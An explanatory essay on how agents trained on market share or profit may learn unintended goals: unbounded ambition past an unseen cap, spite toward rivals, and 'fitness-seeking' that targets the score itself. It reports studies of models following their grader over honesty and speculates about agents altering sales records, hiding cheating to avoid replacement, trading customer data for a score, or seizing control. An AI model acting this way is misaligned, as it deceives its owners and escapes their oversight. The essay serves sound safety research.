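A developer who trains one agent on market share and another on profit knows the shape of each reward, but not of the goal each agent learns. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward in the situations that come up, and pursuing any of several goals can earn the same reward in all of them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known example in which a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Pursuing either goal earned the same reward as long as the coin stayed there.

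### A ceiling that training never reaches

Suppose a developer rewards a bicycle shop's agent for market share, but only up to 40 per cent, hoping it will learn to want no more than that. Throughout training, the shop's share stays between 5 and 30 per cent. In that range, an agent that wanted as much share as possible would make the same choices and earn the same reward as one that wanted to reach 40 per cent and no more, so the reward can't favour either goal. The difference would appear only once the agent was running a real shop and its share passed 40 per cent.

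The ceiling of 100 per cent can disappear in the same way. If, during training, the town always spends $100,000 a month, a share of 5 to 30 per cent always means sales of $5,000 to $30,000, so an agent could learn to pursue sales instead of share. If it could then expand into other towns, it would have no reason to stop at $100,000. The developer could separate the two goals by varying the size of the market, since $30,000 is 30 per cent of a $100,000 market but only 10 per cent of a $300,000 one.

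An agent may not learn the cap even if it reaches it in training. Suppose the developer lowers the cap to 20 per cent. An agent that wants unlimited share still earns the full reward when it reaches 30 per cent, because the reward doesn't fall above the cap. To teach the cap, the developer has to offer choices in which trying to exceed it risks falling short of it, such as a certain 20 per cent against even odds of 12 or 30 per cent. The unlimited agent takes the gamble because its average share is 21 per cent, but its average reward is only 16, compared with 20 for the certain option. Many choices like this would teach an agent to treat share above 20 per cent as worthless, at least in markets like those it trained in.

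When the training reward is consistent with several goals, predicting which one an agent will learn is mostly guesswork. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill hope that a simple utility function will carry over to unfamiliar situations more reliably, but they admit it is hard to predict which goals are simplest for a neural network. "More share" looks simpler than "more share up to 40 per cent". Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) suggests that reasoning an AI never needs during training may fade, and a cap that never affects the reward could fade for the same reason.

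An unbounded reward might also produce a bounded goal. Some training methods limit how much one update can change the probability of an action, usually to about 20 per cent. Past that point, a larger profit doesn't strengthen the behaviour any further. Redwood Research speculates that this could favour an agent whose valuation of reward levels off as the reward grows.

### From small stakes to enormous ones

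*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether models learn a reward's curve. Thornley and MacAskill's plan to pay AIs for cooperating requires AIs to stay cautious even when they could seize almost everything, but developers can teach that caution only with small sums. Zhang and colleagues trained the small language model Qwen3-8B on choices with prizes of up to $100, using the utility function 1 − e^(−0.01w) to decide which answers were right. They then tested it on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger, telling it to treat the impossible sums as representing resources. Each test question offered a "Cooperate" option with a better chance of a modest payoff and a "Rebel" option with a worse chance of a vastly larger one.

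| Method | What the model learned from | "Cooperate" rate at the largest stakes |
|---|---|---|
| No training | nothing | 2 per cent |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1,000 worked answers to imitate | about 70 per cent |
| Tie training | the same, but 300 questions had two or three equally good options | about 70 per cent |
| Direct preference optimisation | 600 pairs of answers, one cautious and one maximising the average payoff | 52 per cent |
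| Activation steering | no examples to imitate; researchers adjusted its internal activity as it answered | 39 per cent |

Models of other sizes and from other developers gave similar results. The workshop abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* reports that the trained models had slightly lower rates and that steering worked better on Llama than on Qwen or Gemma.

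This is a large improvement on 2 per cent, but Zhang and colleagues don't consider it reliable enough for a failsafe. An AI that cooperated 70 per cent of the time would have less than a 3 per cent chance of cooperating every time if it had ten independent opportunities to rebel. The models also answered hypothetical questions that stated the probabilities, which is much easier than recognising a gamble during a real task.

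The study provides only limited evidence about the unseen cap, because prizes of up to $100 already cover more than half of the curve's rise. Even so, choices at that scale can't show that a ceiling exists. The function ln(1 + w/60) has no maximum, yet for a 50% chance of any prize up to $100, it gives a value within a dollar of the target function's. For a 50% chance of $1 quadrillion, the target function gives a value of $69 and the logarithm gives about $245 million. The models cooperated at a high rate when the stakes were enormous, which suggests that they learned something closer to the bounded curve, or perhaps a simpler rule, such as taking the likelier payoff.

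*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* provides some evidence that the models had partly learned the format of the questions. It repeated the three training methods on four newer models and then changed the test, for example by hiding the decision inside a longer task or replacing the probabilities with words like "likely". On these altered tests, the two Qwen models chose correctly only about half the time. When asked to divide a budget instead of choosing from a menu, models trained in this way often put all of it on the gamble. The two Gemma models did better.

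The same researchers also trained models using a description of a risk-averse character. They put the description in the prompt of one copy of a model, then trained another copy to respond the same way without seeing it. The best Qwen models trained this way scored 90 and 95 per cent on the altered tests. But the larger Gemma model became too cautious, turning down gambles it should have accepted under the target function. All four models also became more inclined to prefer a small reward now to a larger one later, which the researchers had not intended.

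Models can also acquire an attitude to risk that no developer chose. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 values a gamble at about 5 per cent less than its average payoff when $10 is at stake, and about 15 per cent less at $10 million. Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick stay close to risk-neutral throughout. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) studied 50 models and found that training models to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. These shifts are reassuring but far too small to do what Thornley and MacAskill want. A model that applies a 15 per cent discount to a gamble worth $10 million on average still values it at $8.5 million, whereas their example AI would accept $69 instead of a 50 per cent chance of any prize, however large.

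### From beating rivals to wanting them to lose

Rewards that compare an agent with its rivals are also ambiguous. Taking a customer from a rival raises the agent's sales and lowers the rival's, and the agent could learn to want either result. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) calls an agent spiteful if, at least in some conditions, it wants to frustrate others as an end in itself. An agent that only wants market share isn't spiteful in this sense, however much damage it does. If a rival closed its bicycle shop and opened a restaurant, the first agent would lose interest in the rival, while a spiteful agent might try to ruin the restaurant too.

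Training can reward spite directly when developers select agents by rank. If only the top scorer survives, an agent can improve its chance of surviving by lowering a rival's score. Suppose a developer runs two agents in one market and keeps the one that earns more. The first is on course to earn $70,000 and the second $75,000. If the first gives up $2,000 to cost the second $10,000, it survives with $68,000 against the second's $65,000. Repeated selection of this kind would favour agents that like hurting competitors, even though the developer measured only profit.

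Spite can also bring an agent better deals, because others give way to someone who will accept heavy losses in a fight. Selecting only for an agent's own profit can therefore favour spite. In the earlier duopoly, a firm earned more by maximising its profit lead than by maximising profit, because its rival cut back. This advantage depends on the rival knowing the firm's goal. Macé and colleagues note that, in the theoretical models, selection doesn't favour spiteful preferences when nobody can observe them.

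An agent may also pick up spite by imitating people, who often retaliate when it does them no good. Negotiators tend to overestimate how much of one side's gain is the other's loss. A model trained on their behaviour might make the same assumption when running a business, even if it was told only to make a profit.

Finally, spite may come from threats that training never tests. Suppose two agents keep their prices high because each would answer any undercutting with a permanent price war. If neither ever undercuts the other, neither carries out its threat, so training never softens it, as with the unseen cap. When a real competitor later cuts its price by mistake, the agent might continue the price war long after it stopped making sense.

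Macé and colleagues base these explanations on theory and research about people, not experiments with AI. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) likewise considers it plausible that competitive training selects for aggression, deception and risk-seeking as well as spite. But it says researchers largely don't know whether agents rewarded for relative performance are more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for absolute performance. El and Zou's experiment on competing for an audience doesn't answer that question either.

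Selection alone doesn't determine what agents become. In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, described in the same report, language models played a cooperation game over several generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Populations of Claude models cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time throughout. GPT-4 populations started at around 70 per cent and declined, while Gemini populations were often below 60 per cent. The models' earlier training seems to have mattered at least as much as the selection pressure.

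### Can developers train spite away?

Macé and colleagues advise developers to select agents on absolute performance when candidates interact, to give some reward for benefiting others, and to replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. But zero-sum games are attractive for training. *SPIRAL* (2025) teaches language models to reason by having one model play both sides of such games. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) trains agents in conversational games that typically give +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. That reward is bounded, but the bound doesn't discourage an agent from wanting its opponent to lose.

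Switching to an absolute reward may not remove the comparison, because some training methods add one. One common method, group relative policy optimisation, runs several attempts at the same task and strengthens the behaviour in those that score above the group's average. A profit of $30 strengthens the agent's behaviour if the average is $25 and weakens it if the average is $35. Redwood Research points out that if one attempt could sabotage the others, training would favour the sabotage. Developers can prevent this by running each attempt in its own copy of the market, much as Oesterheld would keep contestants from playing those they are ranked against.

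Macé and colleagues doubt that developers can reliably shape the goals of an AI that has already turned out differently from what they intended in other ways. If the AI's final goal develops from habits it formed early in training, developers would have to predict which habits a reward produces and what goal those habits turn into. If the early habits don't affect the final goal, the reward still has to produce a goal that extends to new situations as intended, rather than an AI that only pretends to share it. Macé and colleagues still think the work is worth continuing because some of the changes might be easy to make.

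Removing spite could also make an agent easier to exploit. A competitor that knows a shop's agent will never fight a losing price war can demand more from it. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, partly because other agents may not know how spiteful an AI is. This is plausible, but it also weakens one explanation for spite, since rivals who can't see that an agent is spiteful have no reason to give way to it. An agent can also deter rivals without spite, by punishing them only when doing so is likely to benefit it later.

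### When the agent wants the score itself

An agent trained on market share or profit might learn to want a high score instead, because trying to score well earns the reward whichever one the score measures. *Fitness-Seekers* calls AIs "fitness-seekers" if they want high reward or a closely related sign of success, such as developers choosing to deploy them.

Experimental evidence supports part of this. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, took several versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the program that graded the model's answers preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred another. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. If the copy trained to believe that the grader liked the first style used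 it 70 per cent of the time, and the copy trained to believe the opposite used it 40 per cent of the time, the 30-point difference measured how far the model followed the grader.

This difference tended to grow during training, while a similar measure for users and leadership stayed near zero. The later version's honesty, including whether it kept a promise not to use a forbidden tool, also depended much more on what it thought the grader rewarded. In another test, when asked for a random odd number, a late version answered 4 because stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The experiments don't show whether the model valued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. They also used unfinished versions of o3, so they are weaker evidence about released models.

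Choosing market share or profit as the objective for a shop agent of this kind would mainly affect which figures it tried to improve. It might persuade the owner to count only vending machines as the market if it were scored on share. An agent scored on profit might swap overpriced coffee with another firm, as GPT-6 Astra did. In either case, the agent would have little reason to sabotage a rival if changing the records was easier, and it might also be easy to satisfy.

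Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), which calls its analysis speculative, argues that such an agent could still be dangerous. A competitor could promise it a high score in return for the shop's customer list. Its goals might also change while it worked, especially if one copy developed a more ambitious goal and passed it on to others through shared notes. And an agent powerful enough to take control might do so to make sure nobody ever lowered its score, which is Bostrom's argument about certainty applied to a recorded score instead of ten paperclips.

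How far an agent would go to raise its score depends partly on the period the score covers. If it cares only about this month's score, it has little reason to lease every shopfront in town for ten years. The leases could be worthwhile if it treats its whole working life as one task, and so could more ambitious attempts to gain control. An owner might therefore restrain a score-seeking agent more by shortening the period than by switching from profit to market share.

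Training against visible cheating might make the remaining cheating harder to detect. Suppose an owner replaces every agent it catches altering the sales records. The agents that remain may be honest, or they may care about staying in use and have learned to hide what they do. Redwood Research considers the second kind more dangerous, partly because it has reason to avoid notice. Such an agent also has a relative goal that the owner never chose. If there is only one shop to run, the agent stays in use only if the owner prefers it to the other candidates, whether the owner compares them by profit or by market share.
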